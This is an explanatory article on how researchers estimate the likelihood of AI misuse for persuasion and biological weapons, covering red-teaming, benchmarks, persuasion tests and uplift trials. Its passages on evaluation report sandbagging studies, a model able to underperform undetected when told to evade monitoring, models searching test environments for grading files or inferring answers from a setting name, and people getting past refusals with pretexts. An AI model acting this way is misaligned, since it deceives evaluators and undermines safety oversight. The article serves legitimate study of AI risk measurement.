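# How researchers estimate the likelihood of deliberate AI misuse for persuasion and biological weapons

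## What does it mean to estimate the likelihood of AI misuse?

Deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm. Estimating its likelihood means judging how probable a particular misuse is within a given period. For example, researchers might estimate the probability that someone will use a chatbot to help run a covert propaganda campaign in the next year, or to help make a biological weapon in the next decade. The systems are mostly general-purpose, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them on huge collections of text and cannot list in advance everything the models will be able to do, so nobody can identify every possible misuse from a design document.

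Decisions already rest on such estimates. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Fear of misuse also drives arguments about whether companies should let anyone download their models, how governments should regulate them and whether development should stop. Yet in *The PPOu Framework*, which sets out a method for studying misuse, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) observed that it was often unclear whether such fears overstated or understated the risk.

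### Likelihood, severity and intent

Likelihood is the probability of a harm, while risk combines that probability with the harm's severity. In its policymaker summary of the framework, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University leaves severity to other research, with good reason. A campaign of fake comments on a local news site may be close to certain this year but do very little damage, while a man-made epidemic may be extremely improbable but kill millions. Someone told only that both are "serious risks" cannot tell whether to spend money on preventing the event or on limiting the damage.

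Misuse also requires intent. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Some harms involve neither. For example, a company may tune a companion app to keep people talking, and some users may come to depend on it or become more attached to harmful beliefs, though nobody meant to hurt them. The role of intent affects how researchers can estimate likelihood. A developer can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice by asking it thousands of medical questions, but questioning the chatbot cannot show how many people want to poison a city or what they would try next if it refused.

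### The model, the actor and the defences

Goldstein and Sastry treat likelihood as dependent on both the model and the threat actor's skills, resources and intentions. A threat actor is any person, group or state that might attempt the misuse. The same model can therefore be dangerous in one person's hands and useless in another's. A threat model is an explicit account of who would misuse the system, for what purpose, by which steps and with what resources.

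Developers' published threat models often give little detail about potential attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected every description of such people in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, which builds coding models, was unusually specific about cyberattacks. It described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing. Other developers referred to "low skill" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor.

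A company testing a model may let it try a task five times or a hundred times and count one success as a pass. The hundred-try score is realistic only if the imagined attacker has the time and money for that many attempts and could recognise one good answer among ninety-nine bad ones. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify six attributes of the attacker before they start: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. All six concern what an actor could do, and estimating how many such actors want to do it is a separate and harder problem.

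Defences also affect the likelihood of misuse, so it may differ considerably between two equally capable models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. Social media platforms take down fake accounts, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a private copy and remove its safeguards.

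### Three stages of evidence

Goldstein and Sastry take one system, X, and one misuse, Y, and assess the pair in three stages. Plausibility is whether X can do Y at all, performance is how well X can do Y, and observed use is whether anyone uses X for Y in the real world.

Researchers first have to choose which misuse to study, because a general-purpose system has an almost endless number of possible misuses. They narrow these down by asking specialists, looking at how people abused earlier technologies, working through published lists of risks, following policymakers' concerns or building threat models. The paper calls this step Stage 0 and says little more about it, though everything afterwards depends on it.

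A single success is enough to show that misuse is plausible, and it need not be at the dangerous task itself. If a system can design new, harmless chemical compounds, it is plausible that it could design harmful ones. Researchers look for such successes mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the adversary, and they can do this before release. Finding a success provides much more evidence about feasibility than finding none, because a better prompt, additional tools or further training might bring out an ability that the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest adding a safety margin by treating misuse as plausible if the model nearly succeeds and later improvements could plausibly enable it to succeed.

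Evidence that misuse is plausible does not show whether a competent criminal would bother to use AI. Soice and colleagues (2023) gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a chatbot, and the students got it to suggest four pathogens with pandemic potential. The result attracted attention from policymakers and the press. But as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise did not compare the chatbot with Google or any other tool, so it could not show that the chatbot made anyone more dangerous. Performance research compares AI systems with other tools. It assesses the quality and reliability of a system's output, its cost and its ease of use, using benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), experiments on people and models of an attacker's costs.

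Even an excellent performance study leaves it uncertain who will attempt misuse and what will happen when they face defences. Experiments cannot easily resolve this uncertainty. For example, to learn directly how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian-backed propaganda organisation, would use a new model, researchers would have to give the agency that model.

Observed use is the most direct evidence of the three. Companies monitor their own services, journalists and open-source investigators expose operations, and databases collect the incidents. Goldstein and Sastry want to know exactly what people used the system for, who they were, and how often such cases occur. The answers may differ from what testers expected. For example, analysts might expect terrorists to ask for chemical recipes when they actually want help with timing and logistics. A similar thing happened with encryption. In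 the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

Records of use have a serious weakness because competent wrongdoers hide their activity. If the cases investigators miss differ systematically from the ones they catch, collecting more cases of the same kind will not correct the estimate and may make it less accurate. The records also cover only past systems, and groups that ignored the last generation of models may use the next.

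Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge the limits of their scheme. In practice, the stages of assessment overlap and repeat. Slow performance studies run alongside investigations of use, and when a misuse is discovered in the wild, red-teamers may go back to test for something they had never considered. Researchers can also reduce uncertainty only about the misuses they have thought of. If nobody wonders whether an AI system that imitates voices could break into air traffic radio and cause crashes, nobody will test for it. Goldstein and Sastry also dealt mainly with people using AI, and much less with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. This gap matters more now than it did in 2024, because agents can operate biological design tools and laboratory equipment, according to Bengio and colleagues.

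The framework is most useful for checking how much a given piece of evidence establishes. A surprising number of alarming headlines, for example, rest on plausibility alone. The framework does not produce a percentage.

### Uplift and marginal risk

The student exercise did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. Organisations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

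Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to the risk that would exist without it. Estimating it from uplift, which is how much the system improves people's performance at a task, takes some arithmetic. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people who attempt some harmful task succeed with a search engine, and 6 in 100 succeed with an AI system. It would be accurate to say either that the AI system triples the chance of success or that it adds four percentage points.

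Neither number is enough to work out how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many people try. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.6 a year, or from one every five years to three every five years. With a thousand attempts, it rises from 20 a year to 60. If nobody tries, the AI system adds no harm. Ratios are especially likely to mislead, since a rise from 2 in a million to 6 in a million is also a tripling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute figures by noting that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

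AI may also change the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success per attack, from "volume uplift", an increase in how many attacks people can launch. In the invented example, if making the task easier also raised the number of attempts from ten to twenty a year, expected successes would rise from 0.2 to 1.2, a sixfold increase. An experiment in which researchers tell every participant to attempt the task would detect the tripled success rate but not the increase in attempts.

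The choice of baseline can determine how much risk an AI model appears to add. The baseline in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. Companies often choose something else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a firm's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines in use. If each of five successive models raises attackers' success rate by one percentage point over the model before, every release looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but by the fifth model the rate is five points higher than before the first. *Open Problems* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

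### What a comparison of two groups can establish

To measure uplift, researchers need to know what people would have achieved without the AI system. They therefore recruit a control group, who do the same task under the same conditions but without the AI. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the study is a randomised controlled trial. Differences in skill and motivation between the groups then tend to even out, so researchers can attribute a remaining difference in results to the AI.

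That holds only if the control group doesn't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, swap tips with the other group, or come across AI-written answers in an ordinary web search. Such exposure usually makes the measured uplift too small.

Luck can also mislead. Suppose the invented experiment had 100 people in each group, of whom two succeeded without AI and six with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly a loss of one percentage point to a gain of nine. Such an interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. The difference is not statistically significant, because luck would produce a gap this large fairly often even if the AI made no difference; the usual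 cut-off is 5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to a gain of about two to six points, and the result would be significant.

A result can fail to reach statistical significance even when there is a real effect. The small version of the experiment is compatible with a useless AI system and also with one that adds nine points, so a policymaker would be wrong to take it as reassurance. It is also a mistake to assume that a significant result is important, because a large enough trial can detect a trivial difference. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* repeats this caution from the American Statistical Association. Such misreadings are common enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to them, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence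 intervals, and power*.

### Why persuasion and biological weapons

Persuasion is among the easiest kinds of misuse to study with these methods, and biological weapons are among the hardest. Persuasion is common, and researchers can study it on people who agree to take part. They ask participants how much they agree with a statement, show them an AI-written text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. Sometimes they can also study persuasion outside the laboratory. Kreps and Kriner (2023), whose work Goldstein and Sastry describe, sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written either by people or by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few per cent less often.

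Researchers can also examine real campaigns. Bengio and colleagues cite many attempts to sway political opinion with AI, so someone will almost certainly try it next year. It is less clear how often this happens and whether it works on people who can scroll past the message. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and outside an experiment people also hear from the other side. Researchers also disagree about where honest persuasion ends and manipulation, which means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, begins. Most experiments measure how much opinions changed, which does not show whether anyone was manipulated.

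Almost all of this is reversed for biological weapons. Attacks are rare, so the base rate (the frequency of past events of the same kind) rests on few cases. Researchers cannot ethically have people try to build a real weapon, and Bengio and colleagues note that even a study of AI assistance with weapons work could inadvertently break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead use harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills, and must then argue about how much success at those procedures reveals about the ability to build a weapon. Governments classify much of the remaining evidence.

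Not knowing the likelihood of misuse is a bigger problem when the potential harm is severe. If an attack could kill on a vast scale, the difference between an attempt having no chance of success and one chance in 10,000 matters a great deal, but a trial with a few hundred participants is too small to detect it.

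## What can be learned by testing the model alone?

Researchers can test a model by letting specialists probe it freely, which is called red-teaming, or by scoring it on a benchmark. Neither method requires recruiting volunteers or waiting for criminals to misuse the model.

### How a red-team exercise works

A red team starts by choosing one misuse. Suppose it chooses a campaign in which fake residents comment on a town's news site to stop a housing scheme. The team lists the skills this needs: writing in dozens of distinct voices, keeping each character's story consistent for weeks, and answering real residents who argue back. Before testing the model, it also decides what would count as success, perhaps 50 comments that the site's moderators cannot tell from genuine ones, because a team that decides afterwards can count almost any fluent answer as a success.

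Specialists then try to get the model to do the task by rewording requests, giving it extra software, letting it retry after a failure or training it further. Finally, someone judges the output, ideally a person who did not write the prompts and does not know which comments came from the model.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also builds benchmarks, carried out an open-ended exercise of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio had access to the model for a week, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with it. The model usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical details, though a harmless-sounding reason for asking sometimes weakened its refusals. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched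 those in an unpublished study. SecureBio judged that the refusals probably limited what a novice could get, but that an experienced scientist might still gain from the model's advice. A determined group could spend far more than 22 hours, and SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards.

### Who does the testing

A company's own employees know the model best and can often get the most out of it. But Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees may know little about virology or propaganda, may share their colleagues' blind spots, and may play down a risk if they think the company wants to ship the product.

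Outside contractors bring a wider range of expertise and can raise the alarm if a company releases a model too early. But they often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which may deter them from speaking up when a company misdescribes their results. A company might also set up an exercise mainly to reassure regulators.

An independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, could oversee the testing instead. It could vet each specialist once instead of once per company, decide how much confidentiality is justified, and set rules for handling dangerous findings. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that governments might run a few mandatory tests and leave a larger number of lower-risk ones to companies.

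Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well these tests work. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests and found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk at all. The others often left out details that would be of little use to a terrorist, such as who did the red-teaming and how much effort went into bringing out the model's abilities. Outside tests may deserve more trust, because companies can avoid costly safeguards by testing or reporting too little. But outside testers often cannot get the newest models before release, and when they can, it is at the company's invitation. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI provided access to the model and advice on getting the best performance from it, while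 SecureBio kept control of the methods.

### Automated red-teaming

Specialists are scarce, so developers also have AI models play the adversary. One model writes an attack, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker then revises its attempt, and the loop can run thousands of times. The approach is promising partly because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports that half the prompts in some tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so that Astra could not do well merely by learning to resist familiar attacks.

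People still write the instructions that start the process, and the wording affects what the attackers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some instructions only told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others gave hundreds of words of rules and categories. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks.

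The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, all written for human testers, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 prompts from each version and used them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Instructions that included examples were associated with more successful attacks, and those that included explicit definitions of harm were associated with fewer. The patterns also appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

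Every attacker in the experiment was an AI model, and human testers might react differently to the same wording. Even so, two teams could test the same model for the same harm and report different amounts of it because their instructions were worded differently. The share of attacks that succeed in such a test is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers would succeed in practice. Feffer and colleagues go further and call results uninterpretable if the team does not disclose its instructions.

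### The MIT classroom exercise

The student exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was an early and influential example of red-teaming. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, which took up one hour of a course called Safeguarding the Future. Some instructors and students with no scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group had access to several chatbots, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and tried to find out whether the chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic.

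Besides suggesting four viruses, the chatbots explained in outline how scientists produce such viruses and pointed to published laboratory protocols. They also offered ideas about suppliers and outside laboratories that might do work the students could not. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third group, which claimed to be worried about laboratory safety, met no refusals.

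This understandably alarmed policymakers. In an hour, people with no training had sketched several stages of a plan that would once have needed a specialist, and the safeguards had barely slowed them down. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a virus able to cause a pandemic, chatbots would make it accessible to people with almost no laboratory training.

Their paper also gives reasons for caution. The chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert reliably through causing a pandemic, none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one, and the chatbots missed an important technical obstacle. The authors called the study a "qualitative classroom exercise". They had no detailed records and relied on what each group reported at the end. The students had also heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they may have known better than most novices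 what to ask.

A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison with a search engine. If a fourth group using only a search engine had found the same viruses and protocols, the chatbots would have added little except perhaps speed, and if it had found nothing, they would have added a great deal. The chatbots may not even have supplied everything the students found, because the students could use search engines on their own devices throughout. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, treated as an open question whether chatbots taught people about dangerous biology any better than search engines did. Answering that question required studies with an internet-only group, such as RAND's.

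Some persuasion research has the same gap. Goldstein and Sastry cite 2020 work by McGuffie and Newhouse on whether language models could write extremist recruiting material. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested more systematically whether models would try to persuade someone on harmful topics. One model played the persuader, and another judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. Three researchers labelled a sample by hand and found that the judge model's labels reliably matched their own. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports that models in the experiment often attempted persuasion on harmful topics they would refuse to help with directly. But an attempt may persuade nobody, and an extremist recruiter would care whether readers joined and whether the model's pitch worked better than the group's existing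 leaflets.

### When testers find nothing

Because of the elicitation problem, a red team that gets no dangerous answer may have asked badly. Even small changes in wording can affect the result. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. Limits set by the test can also affect the result. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran a debate test on fifteen models with a cap on message length, and the models ranked in a very different order when the cap was removed.

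Refusals can completely hide an ability. In one task, SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could defeat the screening of DNA orders. The version intended for release refused, but a second version without trained refusals succeeded on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. Most users would meet the refusing version, but testing the other version gives better evidence of what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards.

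Testers can also train the model on the dangerous task itself. If the trained model still fails, the ordinary version probably cannot do the task either. Such a failure is not proof, and OpenAI describes all its capability results as a lower bound on what Astra might do.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest basing the safety margin on how much better prompts and tools raised earlier models' scores after testing. To use invented figures, suppose a company would be worried by a score of 60 per cent on some test, and earlier models had gained up to 15 points. It would then treat 45 per cent as a warning. This margin would be too small if someone later found a technique that added 30 points, which may happen.

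A margin also offers little protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, because its score may then be far below the warning level. Researchers have mostly studied sandbagging by telling models to do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) measured each model's normal score on a general knowledge test, then instructed the model to aim for a particular score and compared the results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that other researchers got models to fail tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on other tests.

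One way to catch sandbagging comes from clinical tests for people who feign impairment. Someone who knows nothing will get about half of a set of two-option questions right, so someone who gets nearly all of them wrong must know the answers and be avoiding them. A cleverer faker would get a believable number right, and *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that sandbagging models had already evaded detectors based only on accuracy.

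In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to work out which of five models were underperforming while another team tried to make that difficult. The paper warns that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards, and that a malicious developer could train a model to fail the tests on purpose. By September 2026 OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to evade monitoring. Nobody gave Astra that instruction in its biology tests, so the finding doesn't show that it deliberately underperformed on them, but it makes a low score from a very capable model less reassuring than before.

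### Biology benchmarks

Every model gets the same questions on a benchmark, so anyone can compare scores across companies and years, which is hard to do with red-team exercises. In a 2025 review, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's published biological risk tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

One of the most widely used tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing therefore rarely works, since four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024. The test excludes openly hazardous material but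 covers methods that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate research.

Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, although they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent in April 2026 and beat every expert who had taken the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 per cent in September, though it still got more than four in ten questions wrong under the strict marking.

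SecureBio has built similar tests on other subjects. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the company's new model, Beam, with twelve others whose weights anyone can download. The table shows the best of those thirteen scores next to recent results for OpenAI's closed models. Test versions and set-ups differ, so small gaps between the last two columns mean little.

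| Test | What it covers | Expert reference | Recent OpenAI model | Best of 13 downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | Mean of 22.1% | 55.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 56.4% (GLM-5.2), on 107 text-only questions from a revised version; experts scored 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens of special concern | Median below 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) | 61% (Beam) |
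| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | Median below 33% | About 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, in free-form answers | Mean below 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, come close to closed ones on everything except the rarest knowledge.

A model's score can depend heavily on how researchers count refusals. OpenAI has a 60-question test of know-how that people normally pick up only by doing the work. Astra scored 63 per cent, well below the experts' 80 per cent, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between 63 and 90 per cent. SecureBio instead scores only the questions a model answers, which can also mislead. By that measure, Anthropic's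 Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test despite refusing more than 90 per cent of the questions.

### Leaked answers and saturated tests

A model may also score well for reasons unrelated to biology. If the questions and answers are online, it may have seen them in training, so OpenAI keeps some of its tests unpublished. The test software can also leak clues. In one OpenAI test, models had to pick out the successful designs from five candidates without being told how many had succeeded. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that only one had, because the name of a setting contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for that reason. Reflection AI found that several models, including its own, searched their test environment for files that might reveal the grading, but the models found nothing useful that time.

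Some tests based on genetic sequences are easier than they look, because a program can solve them using simple statistics such as sequence length, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The same review notes that tests can also underestimate what a model knows. When developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a lower benchmark score does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

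Saturation is a more common problem. A benchmark is saturated when models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish between them or show further progress. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", and the organisation now runs a public dashboard that will help show when others saturate. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help novices. The exception to saturation among the four is a test of finding errors planted in published protocols, on which Astra scored 41 per cent against an expert mark of 54. Ho and Berg doubted the relevance of the multiple-choice test it came from, since a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

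OpenAI's four newer tests are much harder. Models must predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. But there is no obvious place to set the thresholds. For the three newest tests, OpenAI based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise the thresholds.

### From answering questions to doing the work

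Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This is compatible with the rule for red-teaming, in which success is the informative result, because the two rules concern different conclusions. A high score shows that the model can answer hard questions, but not that an amateur could turn the answers into a weapon. A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best.

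These tests largely leave out two practical obstacles. Laboratory work requires manual skill that people learn by practice, and equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the first obstacle, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it much higher than the others. A fair number of people already have access to the equipment. These two points do not settle how much the obstacles matter, and written questions cannot settle it either.

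Newer benchmarks narrow the gap by making the model act as an agent. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can complete multi-step biological tasks, such as computer-based design and writing code for a laboratory robot. On one of the design tasks, Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts that Reflection AI scored. The set contained only ten problems, though, and a computer program marked the answers. Reflection AI points out that a pass does not show the design would work in a laboratory.

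Anthropic concluded in 2025 that to learn whether a model would be useful to an attacker, researchers need to run trials with real people and compare the model with the internet.

### Can a model stand in for an audience?

Answering a request is closer to carrying out the misuse in persuasion than in biological weapons, because writing the message is a large part of persuading someone. A model tested alone has nobody to persuade, so many researchers use a second model as the listener. The first model argues its case, the listener replies, and the score depends on how far the listener's stated view moves or on what it agrees to do. These tests are cheap to repeat, and they can cover deception that would be unethical to try on people.

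Dementaviciute and colleagues checked whether tests of this kind agree with one another. They adapted nine published methods and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one, the model tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist seeking a donation, and in a third, it must get the listener to say a secret word without noticing. Two of the nine have no listener and only score the model's writing.

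The methods ranked the models in very different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure one general power of persuasion. Seven different models came first on at least one method. The average rank correlation was 0.25 across the eight methods that gave stable results, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Most of the agreement came from the smaller models, which tended to do badly on all the methods. Among the five most advanced models, which matter most to regulators, the average correlation was zero.

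Models sometimes don't follow instructions to manipulate, which explains part of this. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument and among the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation, largely because it declined to take part. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused openly, but when told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it did argue as instructed, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A model with a low manipulation score might therefore be very good at manipulation if someone removed its safeguards.

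The simulated listeners are another source of doubt. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced theirs with a model from another company in two of the tests, the rankings stayed fairly similar (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83). This is somewhat reassuring, but the two language models may differ from people in the same ways. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared two listeners played by language models with a third whose beliefs followed an explicit probability model. Trivial arguments swayed both language models but not the third listener. The choice of listener also changed which persuader looked best, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, seemed much less persuasive when tested on the third listener. People sometimes fall for bad arguments, so resistance to them alone does not make that listener realistic.

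*Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives the simulated listener a personality, because people differ in what persuades them. This may make the simulation more lifelike, but the choice of personality can alter the result. In the test about eating less meat, the two simulated people produced rankings of the fifteen models that were, if anything, opposed, with a correlation of −0.30.

Researchers can learn which simulations to trust only by comparing their results with those from real people, and they have done this for only some of the methods. Dementaviciute and colleagues report strong agreement with human judgements for methods that score written arguments, and mixed agreement for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

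## Does AI help people with biology on paper more than the internet does?

Researchers can run uplift studies with written tasks to learn whether a model's good answers would help people more than a search engine does. The first studies, from 2024, found no clear difference. By 2026 the differences were large, although in the trials that asked for a whole plan, graders still found serious flaws in every plan.

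### How an uplift study works

Researchers first decide whose abilities to measure, since a result for one kind of participant may not hold for another. Even "novice" can mean very different people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used it for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The students in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had all taken at least one university biology course, and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected.

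Researchers then decide what each group may use. The control group has the internet but no chatbots or AI search summaries, while the AI group normally has both AI and the internet. OpenAI told its control group that using AI would disqualify them, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere. Training also matters, because a chatbot will seem less useful than it is if people use it badly. OpenAI taught its participants how to phrase requests and recognise invented answers.

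Ideally, specialists mark the answers against a detailed scheme without knowing who had access to AI. In OpenAI's study, one outside expert marked the answers, a second confirmed the marks, and an AI grader checked them again. Blind grading may not fully work, though. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often took the form of step-by-step lists, so an alert grader could guess which group many of them came from. Longer answers can also earn more marks. OpenAI thought its AI group might have scored higher for completeness partly because chatbots write everything down, while people working from web pages leave out details they have found.

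Finally, researchers must choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on, as most users would find them, or remove them, as a determined attacker might. A study with three groups (internet only, a model with safeguards, and the same model without them) could measure both the danger and how much the safeguards reduce it. None of the main trials had all three groups, and they differed in whether the safeguards were on, so their results are hard to compare.

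### The first trials found no clear difference

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which RAND asked teams of three to plan an attack. Each team played one of four invented groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. For each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two had the internet plus one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. RAND assigned the teams at random. The main comparison included 12 teams, or 36 people. Three more teams took part in side tests, so some accounts give 45 participants.

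Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four scored them for biology and four for operations. They gave provisional scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again. RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which penalises a plan that is much weaker in one respect than the other. One team got 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37 rather than the 2.88 an ordinary average would have given.

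The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan was good enough to carry out.

The models' safeguards were on and affected the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to ordinary searching. The other refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers, and one team thought the model might have slowed them down. RAND had therefore shown little about what the same models could do for someone who got past their refusals.

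In side tests that were not very rigorous, who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two teams with AI but almost no knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third from last of the 15 teams. A team skilled at getting round safeguards came first, with a score of 5.24. But fewer experts scored its plan, and the plan skipped the round of discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs also showed that the team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research.

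OpenAI's study, published the same month, tested individuals. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI based each question on a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. Participants had five hours and typically took about three.

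On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI used. GPT-4 also did not make people faster or their answers more inventive.

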